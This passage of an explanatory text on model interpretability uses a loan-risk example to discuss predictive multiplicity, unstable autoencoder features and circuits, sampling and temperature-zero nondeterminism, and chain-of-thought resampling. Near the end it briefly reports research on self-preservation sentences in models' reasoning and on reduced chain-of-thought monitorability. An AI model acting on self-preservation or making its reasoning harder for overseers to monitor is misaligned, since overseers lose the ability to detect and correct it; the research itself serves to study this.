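| Loan officer | Whether the figure makes sense for this applicant | "4 years in current job (left blank, typical value used)", beside the application form |
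| Applicant | What counted against them and whether it is correct | "You left this blank, so we assumed 4 years", with a way to correct it |
| Auditor | Whether they can rebuild this figure and others like it | The blank entry, the rule for filling it in, the conversion formula and a sample of other files |

### A short test of understanding

*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) describes interpretability as a match between how a person expects a system to behave and how it actually behaves. The lender can measure that match by giving people three tasks:

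1. Predict the output. Give each person ten new applications and a time limit, and ask for the risk in each case. Give the same applications to a second group who have seen past predictions but not the formula, because good answers may only show that the cases were easy. For the lottery, ask what percentage of such applicants the software would refuse, then reveal u and ask for the decision.
2. Spot an error. Plant faults in a few applications, such as an unmarked guess or a missed payment that belongs to someone else, without saying how many there are. Count false alarms too, since someone who objects to every application will catch every fault.
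3. State what a variable means. Hand over a raw payment record and ask how many missed payments the model would count. Zytek and colleagues describe a similar test by Yadav and colleagues, who gave 35 people the definition and formula of each input and asked them to calculate its value from new data.

Each audience should take the test with the display it will use, and the lender should set the pass mark beforehand. The lender can record how confident people feel but shouldn't count this towards the result, because Kaur and colleagues' participants were confident while missing most of the faults. The number of people tested also matters, because even if twenty officers all catch a planted error, the true share who would miss it could still be as high as 14%.

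## Checking whether an explanation survives retraining

An officer who passes all three tasks understands the formula the lender uses today. If the lender retrains the model next month, even on the same loans, she may have to learn a different formula and give applicants different reasons.

### How the same records produce different models

Starting values can affect which parameters training finds when the training penalty has more than one low point. Suppose a model has one parameter w and the penalty (w² − 1)², which is zero at w = 1 and at w = −1. A program that always moves downhill ends at 1 if it starts above zero and at −1 if it starts below. Both runs fit equally well, but someone reading the parameter would see opposite signs.

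The order of the data matters when a program updates its parameters after each batch and stops before they settle. Suppose a parameter starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each value in the data. It ends at 0.5 if the values are 0 and then 1, but at 0.25 if they are 1 and then 0. The effect can build up in a neural network, because how much an example changes the network depends on the network's error on that example at the time. Søgaard points out that two copies of a network given the same data in different orders are therefore influenced by different examples.

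Many programs also train on a random part of the records. If 31 of 100 similar borrowers defaulted, about four in five random samples of 50 of those borrowers will include between 13 and 18 of the defaults. One run could easily produce a risk estimate of 26% and another 36%.

Only the random selection of records affects the loan model, provided its training reaches the minimum.

### Five risks for one applicant

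Suppose the lender trains the loan model five times on small random samples of its records, and the five versions predict about equally well overall. For the applicant with two missed payments and four years in the job, they give risks of 0.25, 0.28, 0.31, 0.34 and 0.37. The average is 0.31, and the variance between models is the average squared distance from it:

(0.06² + 0.03² + 0² + 0.03² + 0.06²) / 5 = 0.0018

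The outcome is 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 otherwise. With a default probability of 0.31, its variance is 0.31 × 0.69, or 0.2139. Differences between the models therefore make up less than 1% of that variance, and the rest is uncertainty about what this borrower will do. A developer who looked only at these figures might conclude that retraining hardly matters.

But if the lender drops its lottery and declines everyone with a risk above 0.30, two of the five models approve this applicant and three decline. Two models picked at random would disagree 60% of the time. An applicant whose five risks ran from 0.05 to 0.17 would have the same variance, but all five models would approve that loan.

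The reasons can differ too. The models that gave 0.25 and 0.37 might be:

z = −1.7 + 0.5m − 0.1y

z = −2.2 + 0.9m − 0.03y

Both formulas are as easy to read as the original. In the first, five years in the job offset one missed payment, and in the second it takes thirty years. An officer using the first formula would tell the applicant that staying in the job will help, while one using the second would say it makes almost no difference.

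### How often equally accurate models disagree

Predictive multiplicity occurs when models with nearly the same accuracy make conflicting predictions about individuals. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measure it in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model. Discrepancy is the largest share whose predictions would change if the developer switched to any one competing model.

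Ambiguity can be much higher than discrepancy. In one of their examples, 100 people fall into four groups of 25, and each of four models is wrong about a different group, so every model is 75% accurate. Switching from any model to another changes 50 predictions, so the discrepancy is 50%. But every person gets a conflicting prediction from at least one model, so the ambiguity is 100%.

Accuracy limits the discrepancy, because two yes-or-no models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong. If the best model is wrong about 20% of people and its competitor about 21%, they can disagree about at most 41% of people.

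Marx and colleagues measured both quantities on records of people scored by COMPAS, the reoffending score, using linear models and a search method that can find the exact worst case. A model 1% less accurate than the best one changed the predictions for over 17% of people, and 44% had a prediction that depended on the choice of model. Linear models are readable, so restricting the choice to readable models does not prevent the problem. The problem can also affect some groups more than others. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), which extends these measures to predicted risks, reports an ambiguity in predicting rearrest of 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people.

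These worst cases probably overstate what a lender would see from changing only the seed, since the lender isn't searching for the model whose predictions differ most. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, tested something closer to ordinary retraining. They trained 1,500 networks on medical images, in groups of 50 that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. The share of images on which a group did not fully agree ranged from 1.2%, for one network design on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasound. These figures count a 49-to-1 split the same as an even split, and the ultrasound networks had only 546 training images.

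It is less certain that the networks in each group were equally good. When Lockfisch and colleagues compared overall accuracies, only two networks were statistically significantly worse than the best in their group. A more sensitive test compares which images each network gets wrong. For one design on abdominal scans, it distinguished the best network from all but about 12% of the others. Some of that gap may be luck, since the highest scorer among 50 networks is likely to have benefited from chance.

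Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, give a more reassuring result for readable models. They used records of about 17,500 prison releases in Catalonia to build scoring formulas with whole-number weights, and required that an adverse factor never lower the risk. Formulas with different weights still agreed about individuals much more often than in the theoretical worst case. A lender can't assume that its own models will agree as often, but it can count how often they disagree.

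### Models that agree until something changes

Models can also agree on every past record but disagree on later ones. Lin and colleagues describe underspecification as the problem that learning procedures can perform almost identically on the same training data but give substantially different results after the environment changes.

The formulas with late fees show how this happens. As long as the number of late fees, f, equals the number of missed payments, m, the terms 0.8m, 0.4m + 0.4f and 1.5m − 0.7f are interchangeable. Suppose the lender then stops charging late fees, so f is 0 for everyone. For an applicant with two missed payments and four years in the job, the three versions give risks of 31%, 17% and 65%. Testing the three versions on old loans could not have shown which one to trust, because they made identical predictions for those loans.

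The lender can still get a warning from retraining if f is nearly, but not exactly, equal to m. In that case, f's parameter will vary widely between random samples. The lender would then know that it can't tell from its records what late fees mean, and could drop the fees from the model before changing its policy.

### Comparing curves between runs

In a generalized additive model (GAM), the lender has to compare whole curves. It should first shift each curve so that its average over the borrowers is zero, and adjust the constant β₀ to compensate. Otherwise equivalent models from two runs can look different, since adding 0.5 to every point of a curve and subtracting 0.5 from β₀ leaves all predictions unchanged.

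Averaging strongly affects how much the curves then move. Suppose boosted curves fitted to single random resamples typically differ from their average by 0.2 at two missed payments, enough to change the odds of default by about a fifth. The curve from a program that fits only one resample would vary by that much whenever the seed changed. The Explainable Boosting Machine averages its curves, so with 100 resamples the typical change between seeds would fall to 0.2/√100 = 0.02, too small to notice on a graph.

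The old loans are the same, so the error band from the resamples would still extend 0.2 on either side of the curve. The smaller change doesn't mean that the lender knows the effect of missed payments ten times as precisely, so a vendor who demonstrates stability by changing the seed should also show the error band.

The heat maps for pairs of variables can change more abruptly. If two pairs are nearly tied for the last place in the model, a new seed may swap one for the other, and the curves of their variables will shift as well. The lender can plot the curves from twenty seeds on one graph and mark any stretch where risk rises on some curves and falls on others.

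### Features found inside a neural network

Researchers can also get different explanations of a network that stays exactly the same, if they discover its variables with a method that itself needs training. The most common such method is the sparse autoencoder. At each layer, a language model represents a piece of text as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Single numbers in the list tend to respond to many unrelated things, so reading them one at a time reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a few active features, as follows:

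1. The encoder multiplies the list by learned weights to get a score for each feature in a large catalogue, for example 16,384 of them.
2. It keeps the 64 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. This is the TopK design. An older design, ReLU with a penalty, lets the number vary and penalises large total scores.
3. Each feature has a direction, which is a list as long as the original one. The decoder multiplies the active features' directions by their scores and adds them up to rebuild the original list.
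4. Training adjusts the weights and directions to make the rebuilt list as close as possible to the original.

Researchers then look at the text that activates each feature and give it a name, such as "percentage signs after numbers".

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders on one layer of a small language model, Pythia 160M. Both saw the same text in the same order, and only their starting weights differed. They paired features across the two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if the features pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. Only 42% of about 33,000 features were shared. For a larger model, Llama 3 8B, 30% of about 131,000 features were shared.

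Some of the features that appeared in only one run were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its nearest counterpart in the other run responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher with only the second autoencoder might never have learned that the model tracks such citations. However, an earlier paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), reported that its training was robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose attribute the high overlap in earlier studies to smaller autoencoders of the older design, which they also found more stable.

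In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) followed this up with 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. The unstable features contributed much less than the stable ones to rebuilding the original lists. Removing them had barely any effect, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them.

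Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features occupy much the same region in every run, even though the individual directions change. Similarly, two people can describe the same place on a map differently, one by its distance north and east of a town and the other by its distance north-east and north-west. In an artificial test, the researchers built data from 100 known features and placed 20 of them in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 in almost every run, but the features they found in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The test shows that features can be unstable because different sets of directions can describe the same region, but, as the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

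Several changes improve consistency. On GPT-2, the older ReLU design had only 0.3% unstable features, but it captured 83% of the variation in the lists, compared with 89% for TopK with a similar number of active features. Another design, JumpReLU, captured 90%, the same as a TopK autoencoder, and had 4% unstable features instead of 12%, though it used 93 active features on average and TopK used 80. More training helped until about 8% of features were unstable, then made no further difference. The researchers also pooled the features from several runs, removed duplicates, kept those that reappeared most often and trained the result briefly. This gave a more stable catalogue with nearly the same accuracy, but required training several autoencoders to produce one.

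Repeated runs can also expose a false explanation. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, some features still received high-scoring explanations, but few of these reappeared with a new seed.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit is a part of a network that can reproduce some behaviour by itself. Researchers who find one usually try to state the steps it carries out. For example, a network may learn to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. It could compute this as "A or B, and not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both give the same results through different intermediate steps.

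Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units on this task and examined every possible circuit. They found 85 that performed it perfectly, with an average of 536 interpretations each. More than one explanation remained even when they chose the simplest circuit. The task has only four basic inputs, so researchers have little evidence for ruling out interpretations. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer interpretations, but larger networks had more. The last few layers of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits.

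Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2, which had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They searched for circuits with little in common and found two, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that always gave the right name the higher probability. The circuits shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both. Chen and colleagues conclude that each circuit is one valid way to perform the task, not the only mechanism for it.

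Whether the full network uses both circuits is less clear. Removing the first circuit and keeping everything else reduced accuracy to 46%, even though more than 90% of the second circuit remained. Either the few missing connections were important or the rest of the network interfered. A circuit that works alone may therefore do little when the whole network is running.

Circuits that look different can also do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models that were copying sequences of common or rare words. The circuits' connections differed between sets of words, but those found with one set also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections common to most sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The method can detect real differences, as it did in small networks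 that the researchers had trained to follow two separate rules. They recommend extracting a circuit several times and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs.

That makes a circuit more repeatable, but not necessarily specific to the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components were consistent, but removing them hurt performance on other tasks as much as on their own. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific, but few of the neurons recurred across examples of the same task.

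### What the lender can do about disagreement

For the applicant with five different risks, the lender has several options:

| Option | Result for this applicant |
|---|---|
| Report the range | 25% to 37%, with two models approving and three declining |
| Average the models | 31%, declined |
| Use a model that retraining doesn't change | 31% every time, declined |
| Use the lowest risk | 25%, approved |
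| Decide only when all the models agree | No automatic decision |

Reporting a range requires training and checking several models, and someone still has to make the decision. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) lists the range, the variance and the rate of disagreement between pairs of models as separate measures. The range is the easiest to explain, but it can only grow as the lender adds models, so the lender should always report how many models were used.

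Singh and Castillo object that averaging makes models harder to interpret. This is true of trees and rule lists, but averaging the scores of five logistic regressions gives another logistic regression, whose parameters are the averages of theirs. GAMs with the same terms can likewise be combined by averaging their curves. The average also depends on chance, which is a larger problem. If the lender trained another five models, their average for this applicant would fall below 0.30 roughly one time in three.

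Training on all the records until the penalty reaches its minimum gives the same logistic regression every time. This makes the decision repeatable, but other models are still just as accurate. Marx and colleagues found conflicting predictions among linear models of this kind. A more stable method may also be less accurate, as the older autoencoders were.

Singh and Castillo recommend giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the similarly accurate models assigns, and found this effective against arbitrary predictions. The rule gives people the benefit of the doubt, but a lender using it would systematically understate risk, and more so with every model added. The lender would then have to raise its prices or lower its cut-off to cover the losses.

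Lockfisch and colleagues favour leaving a case to an expert unless all the models agree. In their tests this made the remaining predictions more accurate and usually more consistent, but fewer patients got a prediction. This approach also can't catch mistakes that all the models share, and they found such mistakes in chest x-rays. For a lender, the extra work would fall on loan officers, who may disagree with each other as well.

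Another approach is to make the models agree. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) tests an algorithm by Roth and Tolbert that corrects two models where they differ most. If one model predicts that 25% of a group of borrowers will default, the other predicts 37%, and 36% actually default, the algorithm corrects the first model. In the tests, the two models soon became almost identical. But each correction adds an exception to the model's formula, so after fifty corrections the formula is no longer easy to read.

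### Whether an unstable explanation is false

Suppose the lender uses the model that gives 37%, and an officer tells the applicant that two missed payments added 1.8 to the score and four years in the job took off only 0.12. This account correctly describes that model's formula, so retraining can't make it false.

Retraining undermines the broader claim that time in a job hardly affects whether people default, because another model, just as accurate, gives it more than three times the weight. Breiman had the same concern about models that fit equally well. A bank that wants to find a bug in its software only needs an explanation of the model it uses, but an economist who wants to know why people default should not rely on a single run.

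When the network stays the same and only the explanation changes, it matters whether the explanations conflict. Two sets of autoencoder features may describe the same activity equally well. Paulo and Belrose therefore treat the features as a useful way of dividing up a network's activity rather than a complete list of what the model uses. With LIME, much of the variation between explanations is sampling error.

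Two circuits that assign different steps to the same units conflict if each is supposed to be the only correct account. Researchers can change a unit's activity and see which account predicts the result, but Méloux and colleagues found cases where several accounts passed even these tests. They suggest that an explanation may still be good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. They compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

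A correct account of the lender's model may not satisfy a refused applicant. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that people have grounds to question a refusal if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. The officer's figures of 1.8 and 0.12 explain how the chosen formula reached 37%, but not why the lender chose it over the one that gave 25%.

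## Judging language models that sample their outputs

A refused applicant usually gets a letter, and the lender might use a language model to write it. A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. Suppose the loan formula still makes the decision, and the language model receives only the applicant's file and an instruction to give the main reason for the refusal. If an officer runs the model twice on the same file, one letter may give missed payments as the main reason and the other a short time in the job.

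### Three scores and a random number

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe how such a system produces text:

1. Software cuts the text so far into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks.
2. The network computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries.
3. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
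4. A program called the decoder selects one token, often by a random draw.
5. The software adds that token to the text and returns to the second step.

Suppose the letter so far reads "We declined your application mainly because of your", and only three words could follow. "Missed" has a score of 2, "short" has 1 and "low", as in low income, has 0. Softmax takes the exponential of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, then divides each exponential by their total, 11.11, to get probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With only two candidates, softmax would be the logistic function from the loan model, applied to the difference between their scores.

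The decoder then draws a number u between 0 and 1. It picks "missed" if u is below 0.67, "short" if u is between 0.67 and 0.91, and "low" otherwise. This again has the form y = f(x, u), with a new u for every token. About one letter in eleven would give low income as the reason, although the loan formula doesn't use income.

Temperature is a setting that divides every score before softmax takes the exponentials. At a temperature of 0.5, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 4, 2 and 0, which makes the most probable word more probable and the others less probable.

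| Temperature | "Missed" | "Short" | "Low" | Chance that two letters give the same word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 77% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 51% |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 39% |

Temperature can change which word a given draw selects, though it never changes how the words rank by probability. In the letter, a draw of u = 0.70 selects "short" at a temperature of 1 and "missed" at 0.5.

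Developers can also cut off the less probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities reach a chosen total. Keeping the top two words here would leave "missed" with 0.73 and "short" with 0.27, and no letter would mention income. This removes the false reason only because it ranked third. If it had ranked first, lowering the temperature or cutting off the other words would have made it more common.

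The lender can list both outcomes of its lottery, but there are too many possible letters to list. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different continuations of twenty tokens.

### Where the scores come from

The draw is the easiest step to understand, since it compares one number with a few boundaries. The calculation that gave "missed" a score of 2 is the opaque part, and it normally involves no chance. Developers often switch off random parts of a network during training, but they normally stop doing so when the model is in use. With the same weights, text and computing conditions, the scores are then the same every time. Hydari and Iqbal therefore consider it imprecise to call such a model inherently stochastic.

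The last step of the calculation looks much like the loan formula. The network represents the text so far as a list of numbers, and each token's score is a weighted sum of that list plus a constant. In Hydari and Iqbal's invented example, a customer-service system represents the text as 1.0 and 0.5. The token for looking up an order has weights of 2.0 and 1.0 and a constant of 0, so its score is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The token for passing the case to a person has weights of 1.0 and 0.5 and a constant of 0.1, so its score is 1.35.

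Anyone can do these sums, but nobody has said what the 1.0 and the 0.5 stand for. They come from earlier steps, the most important of which is attention. Attention mixes information from different positions in the text, in proportions that depend on how well the positions match. In the same example, one attention step gives the three words of "refund order please" weights of 31%, 44% and 25%. These weights are easy to read too, but a real network has many layers of such steps, with other calculations between them. Each layer works on the unnamed numbers that the previous one produced. An engineer could check every multiplication and still not be able to say why the letter gave one reason rather than another.

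A designer could try to make the list readable by naming each number, as in a concept bottleneck model. One number might stand for "the file records missed payments" and another for "the letter is giving a reason". The weighted sum would then explain the score. But a general language model would need names for almost everything people write about, and any missing name would reduce its accuracy or encourage concept leakage.

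Another approach is to force most of the network's weights to zero, so that each number it computes depends on only a few earlier ones. An engineer would have fewer connections to trace but would still need to work out what each number meant. The network would also have less room for the many faint patterns that probably help large models predict text. Both designs restrict the model to make it readable, as a generalized additive model does, but language has no equivalent of the lender's two inputs.

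### Asking a language model to draw lots

If the lender also used the language model to run its lottery, with an instruction to refuse an applicant 31% of the time, the decoder would still draw a random number. But the network would set the probabilities of "refuse" and "approve", and nothing guarantees that these would be 0.31 and 0.69.

*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability on 448 problems. Some ask for a random number from a named distribution, some describe a process such as inspecting parts for faults, and others ask for a possible output of a short program or a shuffled list. The researchers gave each problem to a model 100 times at a temperature of 1 and compared the answers with 10,000 correct samples. No model passed more than 40% of the problems. GPT-5.4 passed 15%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 5%, and Qwen-3.5-2B, a much smaller model,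 passed 18%.

The test was lenient. It measures the largest gap between the cumulative shares of the two sets of answers, and with these sample sizes a model fails only if the gap is more than about 22 percentage points. A model that was supposed to refuse 31% of applicants could refuse anywhere from about 9% to 53% and still pass. Abaskohi and colleagues found that many models kept returning one plausible answer, and that letting them reason first helped only somewhat. They cite earlier evidence that models are better at producing random numbers before being trained as assistants.

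Newer models may do better, but the lender does not need to rely on them. Ordinary code can draw u, compare it with p, store both, and then pass the decision to the language model.

### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same output

An officer who wants the same letter every time can set the temperature to zero. Softmax divides by the temperature, and division by zero is undefined, so at this setting the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score. This method, called greedy decoding, should in theory always produce the same text.

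*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, shows that a language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. The researchers asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. They ran this prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time, and got 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

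The differences begin with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it rounds 1,234 down to 1,230, and the second 4 disappears too. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,238, which rounds up to 1,240. Real computers keep more digits, but a network adds so many numbers that tiny differences can reach the final scores. When two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one is higher. From then on the text is different, so later scores can differ by much more.

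Rounding explains why the order of addition changes the result, but not why the order changes between runs. Thinking Machines found that the operations a language model normally uses to generate text don't depend on which part of a sum finishes first. On a graphics processor, the same large matrix multiplication gave exactly the same result 1,000 times in a row. This contradicts the common explanation that results vary because the processor works on many parts of a sum at once and adds them in whatever order they finish.

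The order depends mainly on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and its programs split up the sums differently for different batch sizes. The same set of requests would give the same results, but a customer can't see or control the other requests, so the output varies unpredictably from the customer's side. In y = f(x, u), those other requests are part of u. Like the unrecorded speed of Ashby's pendulum, they make the output look random only to someone who doesn't know about them.

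### Fixing the order of addition

Thinking Machines rewrote the three kinds of operation in which the order of addition matters, so that each request's sums follow the same order whatever the batch size. For attention, a server normally splits a long sum into as many parts as it needs to keep the processor busy. A sum over 1,000 positions might be split into four parts of 250 at one moment and a different number at another. The new version always splits that sum into three parts of 256 and one of 232, so the load on the server no longer affects the result. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

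The remedy makes the system slower. In a test with a smaller model, a standard server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests. The first version with a fixed order took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42. Thinking Machines had put little effort into making it faster, so a well-engineered version would probably have a smaller slowdown.

Later work shows that the effect can be inconsistent. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a single prompt that engineers ran through Qwen3-8B at temperature zero in five settings. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the answer differed from the reference at token 58. In batches of 32 and 128, and among 128 mixed prompts, it matched the reference throughout. A vendor who shows that an answer stays the same in one large batch has therefore not shown that it will stay the same in a small one.

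Servers often store their work on the opening of a text and reuse it when another request begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that this reuse could change the answer even when requests were sent one at a time, so other customers' requests aren't the only cause of variation. A full remedy has to keep the order of addition the same whether or not the server has already processed the opening.

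*CoRun* (2026) offers a different remedy, which pads requests so that the processor always works on the same shapes. In its test, which used sampling with a fixed seed and a temperature of 0.6, three models gave the same tokens for 32 prompts whether each prompt ran alone or in a batch of 32. The answers were at most eight tokens long, far too short to reveal a split like the one at token 103. But the probabilities of the chosen tokens also matched exactly at every step, which is a much stricter check than comparing the tokens alone.

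A developer can also change the model instead of the server. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) examines extra training meant to widen the gap between the two highest scores, so that rounding is less likely to reverse their order. This training can make reversals rarer but cannot eliminate them, and it changes the model's answers to make them repeatable.

### How far the probabilities move

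Comparing finished texts reveals a difference only after a token has changed. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the token probabilities. They tested four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on four kinds of processor, in batches of 2, 4, 8 and 16. They ran each test question 50 times alongside other randomly chosen questions and compared the ten most probable tokens at every step until the texts diverged.

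For about 90% of the probabilities, the highest and lowest values in the 50 runs differed by less than 0.01 percentage points, and for only about 1% did they differ by 5 points or more. However, most of the tokens had probabilities close to zero. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied significantly, and a probability of 0.2 varied about as much as one of 0.8.

The pattern arises from softmax, which converts scores into probabilities. If rounding raises the difference between two tokens' scores by 0.1, a probability of 50% becomes 52.5%, but a probability of 99% becomes only 99.1%. Fu and colleagues confirmed that the scores varied by similar amounts across the whole range, so the effect comes from the conversion. Larger batches produced more variation. Results were similar across the four models and four processors, and across versions of one model with between 270 million and 12 billion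 parameters.

These results mean that an auditor may not be able to repeat a language model's choice from a stored random number alone. Suppose u was 0.66 when the lender's system wrote its letter. The probability of "missed" was 0.67, so the decoder picked "missed". If the server is busier during the audit and that probability falls to 0.65, the same u gives "short". Logging u is enough to repeat the decision in the loan lottery, where p comes from a short sum, but for a language model the lender must also control or record how the server did the calculation.

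Fu and colleagues suggest that developers could use the probabilities from a single run to estimate how easily its answer might change. A long answer with many close choices between tokens would be more likely to change than a short one made of near-certain tokens. However, they tested only one number format and only models that fit on one processor, while large commercial models run on many processors at once.

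### The same score with different answers

Average accuracy can also hide this variation. In *Dataset-Level Metrics Attenuate Non-Determinism*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several rounds instead of adding one token at a time. When they changed settings such as the batch size and the number format, individual answers changed but overall accuracy stayed nearly the same.

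One example question asks which trait a boy most likely inherited. The correct answer is his height. With one number format the model picked the scar on his cheek, and with two others it picked his intelligence. All three answers are wrong, so they get the same mark. Fang and colleagues measure the disagreement with a flip rate, the share of settings that don't give the most common answer. In this example, the flip rate is one in three.

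The flip rate is much better evidence of instability than another of the paper's measures, the standard deviation of results between individual questions. The paper reports that this was about 0.44 at an accuracy of 73%, compared with less than 0.001 for overall accuracy between number formats. But any model that gets 73% of questions right has a standard deviation of √(0.73 × 0.27), or 0.44, between questions, even if it never changes an answer.

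If a lender let such a model decide on loans, a change of server could change which people were refused, even if the refusal rate stayed the same. This is predictive multiplicity again, but it can occur without retraining.

### A repeatable answer can still be unexplained

After Thinking Machines fixed the order of addition, the model gave one answer about Feynman across 1,000 runs instead of 80 different ones. The fix did not explain why the model produced one phrase for his birthplace rather than the other. The model had the same weights and just as many unlabeled numbers as before, and a false statement in its answer would now have appeared in every run.

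Repeatability helps researchers look for explanations of a model's answers. If they change one word of the prompt and get a different answer, they can be sure that the word, rather than server traffic, made the difference. Repeatability also lets an auditor confirm that a logged answer came from the model the vendor names.

Even this benefit can disappear when the model is part of a larger system. An AI agent uses a language model to choose actions, such as searching a database or sending a message, and adds the results to the text for the next step. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed can't keep a web page or a database row from changing. One different token early on may lead to a different search, different results and eventually a different refund decision. To repeat the whole run, someone would have to store the text the model received at each step and everything the outside tools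 returned.

### One chain of reasoning is one sample

Many recent language models produce a chain of thought before their answer. This passage of written reasoning looks like an explanation of the answer, which the scores don't provide. The decoder draws the chain token by token, like any other text, so another run may reach the same answer by different reasoning, or reach a different answer.

*Thought Branches* (2025) argues that a single chain of thought is a "fundamentally inadequate" basis for interpreting a reasoning model, and that researchers should study the range of chains that could follow a prompt. *Thought Anchors* (2025) gives a way to do this, called resampling. A researcher cuts a chain off just before a sentence, generates many new continuations and counts how often each final answer appears, then repeats the process from just after the sentence. If the two sets of counts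 differ a lot, the sentence influenced the answer.

Suppose the lender tries letting a model recommend decisions, and the model produces a four-sentence chain that ends in a refusal. Here are invented results from 100 continuations at each point:

| Last sentence kept | Continuations that end in refusal | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | |
| "The applicant missed two payments last year." | 53 | +3 |
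| "That suggests trouble with cash." | 81 | +28 |
| "Four years in one job is a good sign." | 62 | −19 |
| "Overall, the risk is too high." | 99 | +37 |

Half of the chains that start from the same file end in approval, even though the original chain reads like a steady argument for refusal. The first sentence reports a fact already in the file, and a change of three is well within what chance would produce with 100 continuations. The second sentence accounts for much of the shift toward refusal. The last sentence has the largest effect, mainly because it nearly states the answer.

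Reading a model's chain of thought can suggest the wrong cause for its decision. *Thought Branches* used resampling and found that sentences about self-preservation had only a small effect on models' final decisions, which did not hold up well. A person who read one chain containing such a sentence might easily have taken it for the motive. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares the steps that look important to a judge with the steps that affect the result.

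### What resampling measures

Researchers disagree on how to turn these counts into a measure of importance. Resampling importance measures how much a sentence changes the distribution of answers. It would rate both the second and third sentences as important, without showing that they push the answers in opposite directions. Advantage measures how much a step raises or lowers the model's chance of success, so it does show direction, but it needs a known correct answer.

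A replacement sentence can mean nearly the same thing as the original. If 70 of the 100 new continuations begin with a sentence that also mentions trouble with cash, comparing them with the original will understate how much that idea matters. Counterfactual importance therefore leaves out replacements whose meaning is too close to the original.

Some steps matter even though none of these counts show it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* gives the example of a logical expression that a strong model can evaluate correctly from any point in its chain. Continuations from every point reach the right answer, so no step seems to improve the chance of success, although the model may still need to work through the expression. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports a similar problem with experiments that altered one step at a time. Chains tend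 to be redundant, so a model can often recover the correct answer from the other steps after someone alters an important one. A small effect shows that the model could do without the altered step, but the model may still have used that step in the original run.

Resampling also takes a lot of computation. For a chain of 100 sentences, 100 continuations from each point would produce roughly half a million new sentences. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proposes a method that needs less computation and keeps the original chain. The method hides or removes earlier parts, measures how much less likely each later part becomes, and fits a causal model to the results. It is suited to studying how one chain developed, while resampling is better for learning how the model tends to behave on a given file.

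Both methods work only if the chain contains the reasoning that matters. Even then, a sentence's effect on the answer doesn't explain how the network turned that sentence into scores. The chains may also become less useful. OpenAI has reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, meaning that it is harder to detect what the model is doing from its written reasoning.

### Opacity as a design feature

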